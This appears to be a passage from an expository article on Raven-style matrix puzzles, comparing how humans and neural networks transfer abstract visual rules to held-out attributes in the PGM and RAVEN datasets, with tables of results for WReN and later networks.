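# Applying Abstract Visual Rules to Unseen Stimuli: AI Systems and Humans on Raven-Style Tests

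## Raven's matrices and how transfer to new stimuli is tested

Abstract visual reasoning is the ability to find a relation among pictures, such as "each has one more dot than the last", and use it to work out what a missing picture must look like. A person who has grasped the relation for dots can usually apply it to sizes or shades of grey without further teaching. Psychologists have measured this ability since the 1930s with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a wordless multiple-choice test. Since the late 2010s, AI researchers have given neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, puzzles of the same form to test whether they can apply a rule learned on one kind of picture to another.

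### The test and its rules

The British psychologist John C. Raven had studied under Charles Spearman, who believed that a single general ability, *g*, contributes to all intellectual tasks. Raven built his matrices to measure one part of *g*, called eductive ability. *Error patterns on the Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices Test* (Kunda, Soulières and colleagues, 2016) defines this as the ability to extract and understand information from a complex situation. Each problem shows a grid of geometric figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the figure that completes it from a set of answers. In the Advanced version, which psychologists use with able adults, the grid is 3×3, the blank is at the bottom right and there are eight answers. The term Raven-style matrix covers any puzzle of this form, whether Raven drew it or a computer program generated it.

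Scores on Raven's matrices correlate strongly with scores on many other intelligence tests. Psychologists therefore treat the test as one of the best single measures of *g*, and in particular of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new material without relying on schooling or earlier experience. Gonthier (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, accepts this for educated samples but rejects the common belief that a test without words must be free of cultural influence. People with little practice in reading diagrams, or in naming and handling geometric shapes, can score low for reasons unrelated to how well they reason.

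Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990) give the standard account of what the problems contain in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*. They found that five types of rule cover almost all the problems in the Advanced version.

| Rule type | What it requires of a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | One value throughout the row, which may change in the next row | All the lines in a row are vertical |
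| Quantitative pairwise progression | A value that rises or falls from each panel to the next | One, two, then three black squares |
| Figure addition or subtraction | A third figure that results from adding the first two or taking one from the other | The third panel shows the first two figures joined |
| Distribution of three values | Three different values, once each, in any order | A diamond, a triangle and a square |
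| Distribution of two values | A figure in two of the panels and absent from the remaining one | A vertical line in two panels out of three |

The rule types overlap. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a distribution of two values can also be described as a kind of addition in which a figure that appears in both of the first two panels cancels out. Computer scientists call this relation "exclusive or" (XOR), meaning that the third panel contains whatever appears in exactly one of the first two.

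Most problems combine several rules. In one easy example, each row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square; each row also contains a dark, a striped and a clear line; and the lines in a row all have the same orientation. Only one of the eight answers fits all three rules. Some of the wrong answers fit one rule and break the others, so a test-taker who stops before checking every rule may choose one of them.

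Carpenter and colleagues gave 34 of the problems to 12 university students, who got 31% of them wrong on average. The number of rules in a problem accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between problems. Recordings of the students' eye movements and spoken comments showed that they compared panels in pairs and worked out one rule at a time, so each additional rule made a problem harder by giving them more to keep track of. In a separate experiment, 45 students also worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, using a strategy the experimenters had taught them. Their errors on the matrices and the puzzle correlated at 0.77. A low score on Raven's test can therefore come from losing track of the steps as well as from failing to discover a rule.

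Solvers also make perceptual errors, because they have to decide which elements in the three panels belong together before they can apply a rule. In one hard problem, the rules become visible only when the solver groups the elements by orientation, horizontal with horizontal and vertical with vertical. The more obvious grouping by shape, rectangles with rectangles and curves with curves, doesn't reveal them.

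### A rule in symbols

A test of transfer needs a firmer vocabulary than "the squares get bigger". An attribute is a visual feature that a rule can govern, such as number, size, shade or type of shape. A value is one setting of an attribute: three shapes, or the fourth of ten greys. An abstract rule is a relation among values that makes no mention of any particular attribute. "Increases" is such a rule. If *a* stands for any attribute whose values have an order, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are its values in the three panels of a row, then

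INC(*a*): *a*₁ < *a*₂ < *a*₃.

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, use this rule to explain what they mean by generalisation. They propose training a solver on puzzles where quantities or sizes increase, then testing it on puzzles where only colour intensity increases. As a small example of such a test, let each panel be a triple (number of shapes, size, shade), with higher numbers for larger sizes and darker shades.

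| | Training matrix: INC(number) | Test matrix: INC(shade) |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (1,4,2) (2,4,2) (3,4,2) | (2,4,1) (2,4,2) (2,4,3) |
| Row 2 | (2,4,2) (3,4,2) (4,4,2) | (2,4,3) (2,4,4) (2,4,5) |
| Row 3 | (3,4,2) (4,4,2) ? | (2,4,5) (2,4,6) ? |
| Correct answer | (5,4,2) | (2,4,7) |

Other training matrices do the same with size. Two solvers could get perfect training scores, one by learning INC(*a*), where *a* can be any ordered attribute, and the other by learning separately that number rises and that size rises. The training puzzles can't distinguish these solvers, but the test matrix can, because number and size stay constant there and the second solver has no rule for shade.

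The training puzzles must also contain all the shades from 1 to 7, but never in rising order along a row. Otherwise a solver that could apply the rule might still fail because it couldn't recognize a dark grey it had never been shown. Even then, if shade never affected the right answer in training, a network may have learned to ignore it and may no longer pass on the information that the rule needs. A less demanding design lets other rules govern shade in training and withholds only the combination of shade with "increases".

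### Four kinds of novelty

Any puzzle a solver has not seen before is new in some sense, so reports of "generalisation" can mean very different things. Four kinds of novelty matter for matrices, and the table illustrates them by continuing the example of number, size and shade.

| What is new | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pictures | Number increases in thousands of matrices | Number increases in a matrix that was not among them |
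| Values of a known attribute | Shade increases among light greys | Shade increases among dark greys |
| The combination of rules | Matrices where number increases, and others where the shape type stays constant | Both rules in one matrix |
| The pairing of a rule with an attribute or object | Number and size increase, but never shade | Shade increases |

Most machine-learning evaluations test only on new pictures, which the experimenter gets by shuffling one large pool of examples and setting some aside. A solver can do well on such a test by learning a separate procedure for each pairing of rule and attribute in its training data. New values are harder in one respect, because the network has to handle inputs outside the range it was trained on, but the rule still applies to the same attribute as before. New combinations require the solver to use two familiar procedures at once.

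The subject here is new pairings, which correspond to the everyday feat of spotting a known rule where one has never met it. A held-out pairing is one that researchers keep out of training and use only in the test. It may join a rule to a new attribute, as in the example, or to a new kind of object, as when a network that has met XOR on the colours of lines has to apply it to the colours of shapes. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory where Barrett and colleagues worked, built its 2018 set of matrices around eight regimes, each a way of dividing puzzles between training and test so that the two differ in a known respect.

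### Chance level and the generalisation gap

With eight answers to choose from, a solver that guesses at random is right one time in eight. A score is meaningful only when compared with this chance level of 12.5%. On 1,000 puzzles, a guesser will get about 125 right and will seldom get fewer than 104 or more than 146. On 40 puzzles, luck affects the percentage score much more, and about one guesser in eighteen would get nine or more right, a score of at least 22.5%.

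The generalisation gap is the accuracy on new puzzles of the trained kind minus the accuracy on puzzles with held-out content. Suppose that a network solves 80% of new matrices in which number or size increases and 30% of those in which shade does. The gap is 50 percentage points. The 30% may look like partial success, since it is well above 12.5%, but it need not be. Let the eight answers to the test matrix above be

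(2,4,7), (2,4,6), (2,4,5), (2,4,3), (3,4,6), (2,5,6), (3,4,7) and (2,5,7).

A solver that notices only that number and size stay constant can rule out the four answers with three shapes or with size 5. If it guesses among the other four, it will score 25% on such puzzles without recognizing that the shade increases.

A small gap can also be misleading. A network that scores 20% on the trained kind of puzzle and 15% on the held-out kind has a gap of only 5 points because it learned almost nothing in the first place. The two sets of puzzles may also differ in difficulty. Barrett and colleagues warn that raw test scores can't be compared between their regimes because the regimes differ in underlying complexity. For the same reason, some of the gap may come from harder puzzles rather than a failure to transfer.

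Poorly chosen wrong answers can make the right one identifiable without the matrix. In the list above, six of the eight answers have two shapes, six have size 4, and the most common shades are 6 and 7, with three answers each. A solver that ignores the matrix and picks the most typical answer is left with (2,4,6) and (2,4,7), and will be right half the time. To check for this problem, researchers train a context-blind model, a network that receives only the answer choices. If it scores clearly above chance (12.5%), part of every other model's score may come from patterns in the answer choices rather than from applying the rules.

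Wrong answers can also reveal differences between solvers with the same score. Kunda and colleagues sort mistakes on Raven's test into four types, including repetition, where the test-taker copies a panel next to the blank, and the incomplete correlate, where the answer is right except for one feature. In the example, (2,4,6) would be a repetition and (3,4,7) an incomplete correlate. A solver that keeps choosing (3,4,7) has followed the rule for shade but got the count wrong, while one that keeps choosing (2,4,6) may have found no rule at all.

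### Known and undisclosed training data

Experimenters can withhold a pairing of rule and attribute from a network if they control its training. In one kind of experiment, researchers start with an untrained network and train it only on matrices. Raven's hand-drawn problems are far too few for this (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022, *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*), so researchers write programs that generate more. A generator picks the rules and attributes before drawing the pictures, so every puzzle comes with an exact record of its contents. To withhold "shade increases", the experimenter deletes every training puzzle whose record includes it. If the network then solves test puzzles that use this pairing, it cannot be recalling the pairing from training.

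The other kind of experiment tests large general-purpose models, which companies train on broad collections of text and images, without training them on the test itself. Nobody outside the company can establish what such a model has seen. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than a billion images. It names a few large sources, including the web archive Common Crawl and datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where researchers also publish puzzle sets, but otherwise lists broad categories such as photographs and computer graphics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is even less detailed, describing the data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material.

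Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers and found none that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, judges the first disclosures vague. Most models whose weights anyone can download have a similar problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the full data recipe required by the accepted definition of open source. Among the exceptions, Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's data along with the weights and training code.

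To guard against a model that remembers the answers, researchers can draw new puzzles after its training has ended or keep their puzzles private. But neither step ensures that the puzzles pair a rule with an attribute in a way the model has not seen. A model trained on a billion images and a large part of the web has almost certainly seen things that get darker from left to right, and probably matrix puzzles about them. A high score from such a model shows that it can find and apply the rule in new pictures, but not whether it could extend the rule to an attribute that the rule had never governed in its training data.

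### Why people are an awkward yardstick

Barrett and colleagues declined to give a human score for their matrices because they thought comparing it with their networks' scores would be misleading. The networks had trained on 1.2 million puzzles, while the students whom Carpenter and colleagues tested had seen two simple practice problems. Training a person as heavily as the networks would spoil the test, because people who prepare heavily can learn tricks specific to the test and use them in place of general reasoning.

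People have a different advantage, which is their everyday experience. Santoro, Barrett and colleagues (2018) write in DeepMind's blog post on the work, also called *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, that a test-taker may have learned about progressions by watching plants grow or a bank balance accrue interest. A network trained only on matrices has no such experience. For an adult, "shade increases" is not a held-out pairing, since everyone has seen the sky darken. The same test puzzle therefore requires the network to apply a rule to a new attribute, which the person learned to do years ago. In this respect people resemble general-purpose models more than networks trained from scratch, because their past experience is vast and no experimenter has a record of it.

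Human scores also depend heavily on familiarity with this sort of task. In informal trials of DeepMind's puzzles, people very experienced with such tests could score above 80%, while people new to them often failed to answer all the questions. Gonthier cites a study in which teenagers in Ghana scored close to an English sample on Raven's matrices, but only after spending considerable time getting used to the test. A single "human level" for these puzzles therefore means little unless the study states who was tested and how much practice they had.

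Human transfer also has limits. Barrett and colleagues think that a person who could apply XOR to the colours of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colours of shapes. They are less sure about size, because someone who had mastered XOR on colours might not know what it meant for sizes.

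## DeepMind's 2018 matrices: rules on attributes withheld in training

Barrett and colleagues' 2018 collection, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), was the first large set of Raven-style matrices designed to measure how well neural networks reason. Its eight regimes range from test puzzles that are new only as pictures to test puzzles with a rule for an attribute that had no rules in training. The team's best network did no better than guessing in the hardest regimes. The best networks of 2024 and 2025 solve more than 98% of ordinary PGM puzzles, but they still score close to chance on puzzles with a rule for the colour of shapes if training included no such rules.

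### How the program builds a puzzle

The generating program represents each rule as a triple [relation, object, attribute]. The relation is progression, XOR, OR, AND or consistent union. The object is shape or line, and the attribute is size, type, colour, position or number. For example, [progression, shape, colour] means the shapes' shade of grey moves up the scale from panel to panel, along the rows or the columns.

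Consistent union is the program's name for the "distribution of three values" that Carpenter and colleagues found in Raven's own problems. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) explains that the three logical relations work on the set of values in a panel. If the first panel of a row holds squares and circles, and the second holds circles and stars, then the third holds squares, circles and stars under OR, only circles under AND, and squares and stars under XOR.

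Five relations, two objects and five attributes would give 50 triples, but only 29 are in use.

| Object and attribute | Possible values | Relations in use | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape size | 10 sizes | All five | 5 |
| Shape colour | 10 greys | All five | 5 |
| Shape type | Circle, triangle, square, pentagon, hexagon, octagon, star | All five | 5 |
| Shape number | 0 to 9 | Progression, consistent union | 2 |
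| Shape position | 9 places | XOR, OR, AND | 3 |
| Line colour | 10 greys | All five | 5 |
| Line type | Two diagonals, vertical, horizontal, diamond, circle | All except progression | 4 |

Some of the missing triples make no sense. For example, a progression needs an order, and line types such as diagonal and vertical have none. Number and position also constrain each other, because changing the number of shapes changes which positions are filled. The program therefore never puts rules on both in the same matrix.

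To make a puzzle, the program picks between one and four triples, then chooses values for their attributes that obey the relations. Every other attribute either keeps one value throughout the matrix or varies at random, which the team calls distraction, as long as no accidental rule appears. The program then draws each panel at 80 by 80 pixels. *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (2022) reports that shapes sit in a 3×3 grid on top of line drawings that fill the panel, and that the two vary independently. The review also notes that DeepMind had not released the program, so other researchers have mostly worked with the eight ready-made divisions of the data.

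### The eight regimes

Each regime has its own 1.2 million training puzzles, 20,000 validation puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. The validation puzzles are new but of the same kind as the training puzzles, while the test puzzles contain whatever the regime withholds from training. The generalisation gap is validation accuracy minus test accuracy.

| Regime | What training leaves out | What the test puzzles contain |
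|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the test puzzles themselves | Any triples |
| Interpolation | Every second value of colour and size | Colours and sizes that lie between trained ones |
| Extrapolation | The upper half of the values of colour and size | Colours and sizes beyond the trained range |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 4 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes | Rules on both attributes of a withheld pair |
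| Held-out triple pairs | 40 of the 400 possible pairs of triples | Both triples of a withheld pair |
| Held-out triples | 7 of the 29 triples | At least one withheld triple |
| Held-out line-type | All 4 triples on line type | At least one rule on line type |
| Held-out shape-colour | All 5 triples on shape colour | At least one rule on shape colour |

The last three regimes test held-out pairings and differ in how much they withhold. In the held-out triples regime, training might exclude [progression, shape, colour] but include XOR on shape colour and progression on shape size, so the network is trained on both the rule and the attribute, but never together. The program randomly chose seven triples to withhold, with each attribute appearing in exactly one. There are seven attributes because shape type and line type are separate in the data, as *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive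 Matrices* (2023) points out, and so are shape colour and line colour.

The held-out shape-colour regime goes further by withholding every relation on the colour of shapes. Its training puzzles apply all five relations to the colour of lines and to the size and type of shapes. Shapes of every grey can still appear in training, but their colour is either constant or random and never helps to identify the answer.

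In the extrapolation regime, the test matrices use new attribute values. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) describes the training shapes as lighter and smaller and the test shapes as darker and bigger.

### The Wild Relation Network

The team's own network, the Wild Relation Network (WReN), is named after Mary Wild, who helped her husband John Raven develop the original matrices. It adapts the Relation Network, which some of the same researchers published in 2017. WReN puts each of the eight answers in the blank and scores the completed matrix.

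A small image-processing network first turns every panel into a vector, a list of numbers that describes what the panel contains, and adds a label for the panel's place in the grid. Call the vectors of the eight given panels *x*₁ to *x*₈ and the vector of answer *k* *c*ₖ. Together they form a set of nine, *X*ₖ = {*x*₁, …, *x*₈, *c*ₖ}. A second network, *g*, takes two vectors from this set at a time and produces a vector that describes how the two panels relate. WReN adds up the results for all pairs, and a third network, *f*, turns the total into a single number:

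*s*ₖ = *f* ( Σ *g*(*y*, *z*) ), where the sum runs over all *y* and *z* in *X*ₖ.

Counting both orders of each pair, and each panel paired with itself, the sum has 81 terms. The same *g* handles every one of them, so whatever it learns about comparing two panels is available everywhere in the grid. A standard formula called softmax then converts the eight scores into probabilities,

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₈)),

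and WReN picks the most probable answer. Training adjusts all three networks together to raise the probability of the correct one. Nobody tells WReN what a rule, a shape or a colour is, so it has to work out from pixels and correct answers alone what is worth comparing.

Barrett and colleagues compared WReN with several ordinary networks on the neutral regime.

| Network | How it receives the puzzle | Test accuracy |
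|---|---|---|
| Context-blind ResNet-50 | The eight answers only | 22.4% |
| CNN-MLP, a simple image network | All 16 panels at once | 33.0% |
| LSTM, a network for sequences | One panel after another | 35.8% |
| ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network | All 16 panels at once | 42.0% |
| Wild-ResNet | The matrix with one answer at a time | 48.0% |
| WReN | One answer at a time, panels compared in pairs | 62.6% |

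ResNet-50 was very successful at recognizing objects in photographs, but here it scored only about 20 points higher than a version that couldn't see the matrix. Scoring one answer at a time helped somewhat, as Wild-ResNet shows. The rest of WReN's lead probably comes from comparing panels in pairs. The context-blind score of 22.4% is well above chance, so the answer choices in the neutral regime contain some clues to the correct answer.

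WReN's accuracy also varied widely with the content of the puzzle. Among puzzles with a single rule, it solved 80.1% of those about number but only 26.4% of those about size, where the context-blind network got 16.3%. The team concluded that WReN had trouble telling similar sizes apart. It solved 78.3% of the puzzles about lines and 46.2% of those about shapes. Random variation in irrelevant attributes also lowered its accuracy. Without that variation, WReN solved 78.3% of neutral puzzles, up from 62.6%.

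### WReN's results on withheld content

For the other regimes, the team trained WReN from scratch on each training set. The first three columns of numbers below give its results with ordinary training. The columns marked "with descriptions" give its results when training also required it to describe the rules.

| Regime | Validation | Test | Gap | Context-blind test | Validation, with descriptions | Test, with descriptions |
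|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0 | 62.6 | 0.4 | 22.4 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Interpolation | 79.0 | 64.4 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 92.3 | 67.4 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7 | 27.2 | 19.5 | 12.7 | 73.4 | 51.7 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9 | 41.9 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 74.5 | 56.3 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 11.6 | 80.0 | 20.1 |
| Held-out line-type | 59.5 | 14.4 | 45.1 | 14.4 | 78.1 | 16.4 |
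| Held-out shape-colour | 59.1 | 12.5 | 46.6 | 12.5 | 85.2 | 13.0 |
| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 17.2 | 52.1 | 14.1 | 93.6 | 15.5 |

WReN generalized best to attribute values between those in its training data. It also generalized partly to new combinations of familiar triples, scoring 41.9% on held-out triple pairs. That was nearly 27 points above the context-blind network, so WReN had not simply memorized each combination as a separate kind of puzzle.

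WReN had much more trouble with held-out pairings. On held-out triples it scored 19.0%, against 11.6% for the context-blind network, which may reflect a little transfer. But a test puzzle needs to contain only one withheld triple, so some of those correct answers may have come from familiar rules in the same matrix. In the two regimes that withheld an attribute entirely, both networks scored 14.4% for line type and 12.5% for shape colour, so seeing the matrix did not improve WReN's score.

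On 200,000 test puzzles, random guessing would score between about 12.35% and 12.65% nineteen times out of twenty. A network that scores 14% or 17% has therefore learned something that helps it choose answers, though this may be a pattern in the answers themselves. A second network trained in the same way might score a point or two higher or lower.

The regimes differ in difficulty, which affects the gaps as well as the raw scores. Every test puzzle in the held-out shape-colour regime involves a rule on shapes, which WReN solved less often than rules on lines even when it had trained on both. So some of the 46.6-point gap would probably remain if training had withheld nothing. But difficulty can't explain a fall all the way to chance. This is clearer for later networks, because one that solves 99% of neutral puzzles must be solving nearly all the shape-colour puzzles among them.

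### Training on symbolic explanations

Barrett and colleagues thought that a network might transfer rules better if it were trained to identify them. They labelled each training puzzle with twelve binary digits, one for each object, attribute and relation. The triple [progression, shape, colour] becomes 101000010000, with ones for shape, colour and progression. If the puzzle also contains [progression, shape, number], which is 100100010000, its label is 101100010000, with a one wherever either triple has one.

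WReN then had to predict this description as well as the answer. Training minimized the combined error

*L* = *L*(answer) + *β* · *L*(description),

where *β* sets how much the description counts. The team used *β* = 10 for the second kind of training and *β* = 0 for the ordinary kind.

The extra task raised accuracy on new combinations, from 41.9% to 56.3% on held-out triple pairs and from 27.2% to 51.7% on held-out attribute pairs. Patterns in the answer choices don't explain the improvement, since the context-blind network trained on the same extra task scored close to chance in every regime. On the neutral puzzles, WReN got 87.4% right when its description of the rules was correct and 34.8% when it wasn't. Accuracy dropped more when it got the relation wrong than when it got the object or the attribute wrong.

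But accuracy on the held-out shape-colour puzzles rose only from 12.5% to 13.0%, and accuracy on the extrapolation puzzles fell from 17.2% to 15.5%. WReN had become much better at the kind of puzzle it was trained on in both regimes, so the gap between its accuracy on trained and unseen kinds grew to 72.2 points for shape-colour and 78.1 points for extrapolation.

The form of the descriptions may be part of the reason. They list the relations, objects and attributes in a puzzle's rules, but not which belong together. A matrix with progression on shape size and XOR on line colour has the same description as one with XOR on shape size and progression on line colour. In the held-out shape-colour regime, the "colour" entry is one during training only when a rule governs the colour of lines. A network can predict that entry perfectly while ignoring the colour of shapes, and training favours ignoring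 it because the shapes' greys are random.

MXGNet, a later network, shows the same split. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report in their survey of the field that, with descriptions, MXGNet's accuracy rose from 43.3% to 64.2% on held-out triple pairs and from 33.6% to 69.3% on held-out attribute pairs, but fell from 16.6% to 15.6% on held-out shape-colour.

### Later networks on the same regimes

Most researchers who used PGM after 2018 reported only the neutral regime. In their survey, Małkiński and Mańdziuk counted 32 methods, of which nine had results for all eight regimes, and those nine were variants of four networks. One reason is that each regime requires another training run on 1.2 million puzzles. *Learning to Reason over Visual Objects* (2023), which presents the STSN network, covers only three regimes, citing the size of the dataset. *Dynamic Inference with Neural Interpreters* (2021) covers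 six, omitting held-out line-type and held-out shape-colour. *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning* (2025) uses only the neutral regime.

*Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) gives the fullest recent comparison and introduces a network called PoNG. The table sets the paper's figures beside WReN's. All are test accuracies in per cent, and the year is when each network was published.

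| Network | Year | Neutral | Held-out triple pairs | Held-out triples | Held-out line-type | Held-out shape-colour | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WReN | 2018 | 62.6 | 41.9 | 19.0 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 17.2 |
| SCL | 2020 | 87.1 | 76.6 | 23.0 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| MRNet | 2021 | 93.4 | 55.3 | 25.9 | **30.1** | **16.9** | 19.2 |
| ARII | 2022 | 88.0 | 64.1 | 32.1 | 16.0 | 12.7 | 29.0 |
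| PredRNet | 2023 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 23.4 | 27.3 | 13.1 | 19.7 |
| DRNet | 2024 | **99.1** | 78.1 | **48.8** | 27.9 | 13.1 | 22.2 |
| Slot Abstractor | 2024 | 91.5 | 78.3 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 14.3 | **39.3** |
| PoNG | 2025 | 98.1 | **97.7** | 46.1 | 16.9 | 12.6 | 19.9 |

New combinations of familiar rules no longer give models much trouble. PoNG's accuracy is less than half a percentage point lower on held-out triple pairs than on neutral puzzles. Models have also improved on held-out triples. DRNet, by Zhao, Xu and Si, gets almost half of them right, and PoNG gets slightly fewer.

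MRNet, which Benny, Pekar and Wolf designed to examine every panel at three resolutions, scored highest on both withheld attributes, with 30.1% on line type and 16.9% on shape colour. DRNet and PredRNet came close on line type, with 27.9% and 27.3%. No model in the table scored more than five points above chance on shape colour.

Line type may be easier because the program always centres the line drawings and makes them fill the panel, so OR on line type amounts to laying one panel on top of another. OR on shape position, which the networks see in training, works in much the same way. A network that had learned to overlay panels could then solve some line-type puzzles without treating line type as an attribute, but it could not solve puzzles about shades of grey this way.

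Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024) report the best extrapolation score, 39.3%, in *Slot Abstractors*. Their network splits each panel into objects and then reasons only over comparisons between them. It also has the best interpolation score, 91.6%, though they trained a separate network for each regime. They consider the extrapolation score well below what they would expect of people.

Higher accuracy on trained puzzles has brought little improvement in the hardest regimes. In the survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, the version of SCL in the table above solved 98.3% of validation puzzles in the held-out shape-colour regime but only 12.6% of test puzzles. This gap of 85.7 points is larger than WReN's, which was 46.6. In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) still describe networks with near-perfect scores in the neutral regime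 as falling to near chance on extrapolation and withheld attributes, though they tested their own network on other tasks.

### Can the networks not see the values, or do they ignore them?

A network can fail these tests in at least two ways. Its image-processing part may not register the new content properly, or the part that compares panels may not use the information it receives.

WReN scored 64.4% on interpolation puzzles and 17.2% on extrapolation puzzles. Both types use the same rules on the same attributes and differ only in which greys and sizes are new, so the rules themselves can't explain the gap. Barrett and colleagues suspected that a network that has seen only small, light shapes might produce unreliable vectors for large, dark ones.

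This explanation doesn't apply to held-out shape-colour, because the training images contain shapes of every grey. The second problem seems more likely there. Across 1.2 million puzzles, the colour of shapes never affects the correct answer, and in puzzles with distraction it varies at random, so ignoring it is the right policy for the training set. A network trained from pixels to answers could lose the information very early, if its image-processing part stops recording the colour of shapes, or later, when it compares the panels.

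These stages can be examined separately in the Slot Abstractor. Mondal and colleagues first trained its vision part to redraw images from the neutral regime, which contain the full range of greys and sizes. They then froze that part and trained the reasoning part separately for each regime. With the frozen vision part, the network solved 91.5% of neutral puzzles. If the program picks triples evenly, at least one neutral puzzle in six has a rule on shape colour. Even if all the network's errors fell on those puzzles, it would still have solved about half of them. The vision part must therefore pass on shape colour in a usable form.

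Yet the model scored 14.3% when the same vision part was paired with a reasoning part trained on the held-out shape-colour regime. The failure arose in the reasoning part, which learns which features of two objects to compare. Nothing in its training required it to compare the colours of shapes.

The extrapolation result is harder to interpret. The Slot Abstractor may have done better than the others because its frozen vision part had already been trained on dark and large shapes. But its score of 39.3% was still more than 50 points below its neutral score, so good vision was not enough. Vision may not explain the improvement, either. STSN also starts with pre-trained object vision, though it keeps adjusting it while learning to solve puzzles, and it scored only 20.4% on extrapolation. The two networks also reason differently, since the Slot Abstractor passes on only comparisons between objects.

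Results on held-out triples give more evidence that networks do poorly on held-out shape-colour because shape colour is irrelevant in training. In the held-out triples regime, every attribute matters under some training rule, so training rewards a network for tracking all of them. PoNG scored 46.1% on held-out triples and 12.6% on held-out shape-colour, while DRNet scored 48.8% and 13.1%. The regimes are not equally difficult, but both networks solve nearly all neutral puzzles, which contain the same triples.

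Performance also depends on the kind of training puzzle. In 2019, several members of the DeepMind team published a related set of visual analogies, in which the top row shows a relation on one attribute and the solver must continue the bottom row with the same relation on another. One regime tests shape colour as a new target for the relation. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that PoNG got 81% right and PredRNet 80%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four answers. Both score within a percentage point of chance on PGM's held-out shape-colour regime. The formats are too different for a direct comparison, but every training puzzle in the analogy set requires the network to carry a relation from one attribute to another, whereas a network can solve every PGM training puzzle by learning rules separately for each attribute.

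Training networks on the held-out shape-colour regime without distraction, so that shape colour is constant in every training puzzle, would help to settle how much the random greys contribute. Barrett and colleagues report results without distraction only for the neutral regime. If the score rose clearly above chance, it would mean that networks fail largely because they learn to suppress shape colour during training. If it stayed at 12.5%, the fact that training never requires the attribute would be enough to explain the failure.

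### What people might do with the same puzzles

It is debatable whether a learner should transfer the rule after such training. Read strictly, the 1.2 million training examples show that the colour of shapes is irrelevant. Barrett and colleagues imagined a person who learns XOR on the colour of lines and then applies it to the colour of shapes. That person would presumably notice that the familiar attributes follow no rule and look for one that does. WReN has no such second step, because it scores the eight answers once, using the comparisons it learned in training.

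The team's informal trials did not test whether people could learn from one regime and then solve puzzles with withheld rules. Eyesight would also complicate a formal comparison. For the 18 sample puzzles in their paper, the researchers cut the ten greys and ten sizes to four of each so that readers could tell them apart.

Their doubt about XOR on size shows another difficulty. In PGM the relation has an exact meaning. If one panel contains small and medium shapes and the next contains medium and large ones, the third contains small and large. Someone who had learned XOR only on colours might reasonably wonder whether sizes should cancel out this way or be subtracted from one another. That person could answer wrongly because they had a different idea of what the rule means for sizes, even if they had understood it perfectly for colours.

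## RAVEN and A-I-RAVEN: high scores and held-out attributes

Training on PGM takes so much computation that many researchers have instead used RAVEN, a set of 70,000 puzzles that Chi Zhang and colleagues published in 2019 together with human scores. A network passed the human average that same year, but a flaw in the set let solvers find the right answer without looking at the matrix. The best networks still solve more than 95% of the puzzles in I-RAVEN, a repaired version. They do much worse on A-I-RAVEN, which withholds most of the rules for one or two attributes from training. Even there, part of their score requires no transfer, because a solver that ignores the withheld attribute can still get half the answers right.

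### Seven layouts and four rules

RAVEN has seven layouts, with 10,000 puzzles in each. The simplest has one object in the centre of every panel. Others have a grid of objects, two objects side by side, or objects inside a larger shape. The standard split uses 42,000 puzzles for training, 14,000 for validation and 14,000 for testing.

The rules are constant, progression, arithmetic and distribution of three values. All except arithmetic work as Carpenter and colleagues describe them. In arithmetic, the value in the third panel is the sum or difference of the values in the first two, so one circle and two circles give three. The attributes are number, position, type, size and colour, and the rules always apply along the rows.

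In their survey, Małkiński and Mańdziuk give an average of 6.29 rules per puzzle in RAVEN, against 1.37 in PGM. Counting the rules in each layout gives the same average. A single object or grid has four rules, one for number or position and one each for type, size and colour. Three layouts have one such part and four have two, each with its own rules, so the average is (3 × 4 + 4 × 8) / 7 = 6.29. Many of these rules are "constant", which PGM doesn't count as a rule. But "constant" still helps determine the answer in RAVEN, because an answer of the wrong colour is wrong even if colour never changes along a row.

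Spratley, Ehinger and Miller's *A Closer Look at Generalisation in RAVEN* compares the human scores with those of Rel-Base, a network they introduced in 2020.

| Layout | What a panel contains | People | Rel-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | One object | 95.5% | 97.6% |
| 2×2 grid | Up to four objects | 81.8% | 85.9% |
| 3×3 grid | Up to nine objects | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Left-right | Two objects side by side | 86.4% | 93.5% |
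| Up-down | One object above another | 81.8% | 96.5% |
| Out-in centre | One object inside a larger one | 86.4% | 97.6% |
| Out-in grid | A grid of objects inside a larger one | 81.8% | 83.8% |

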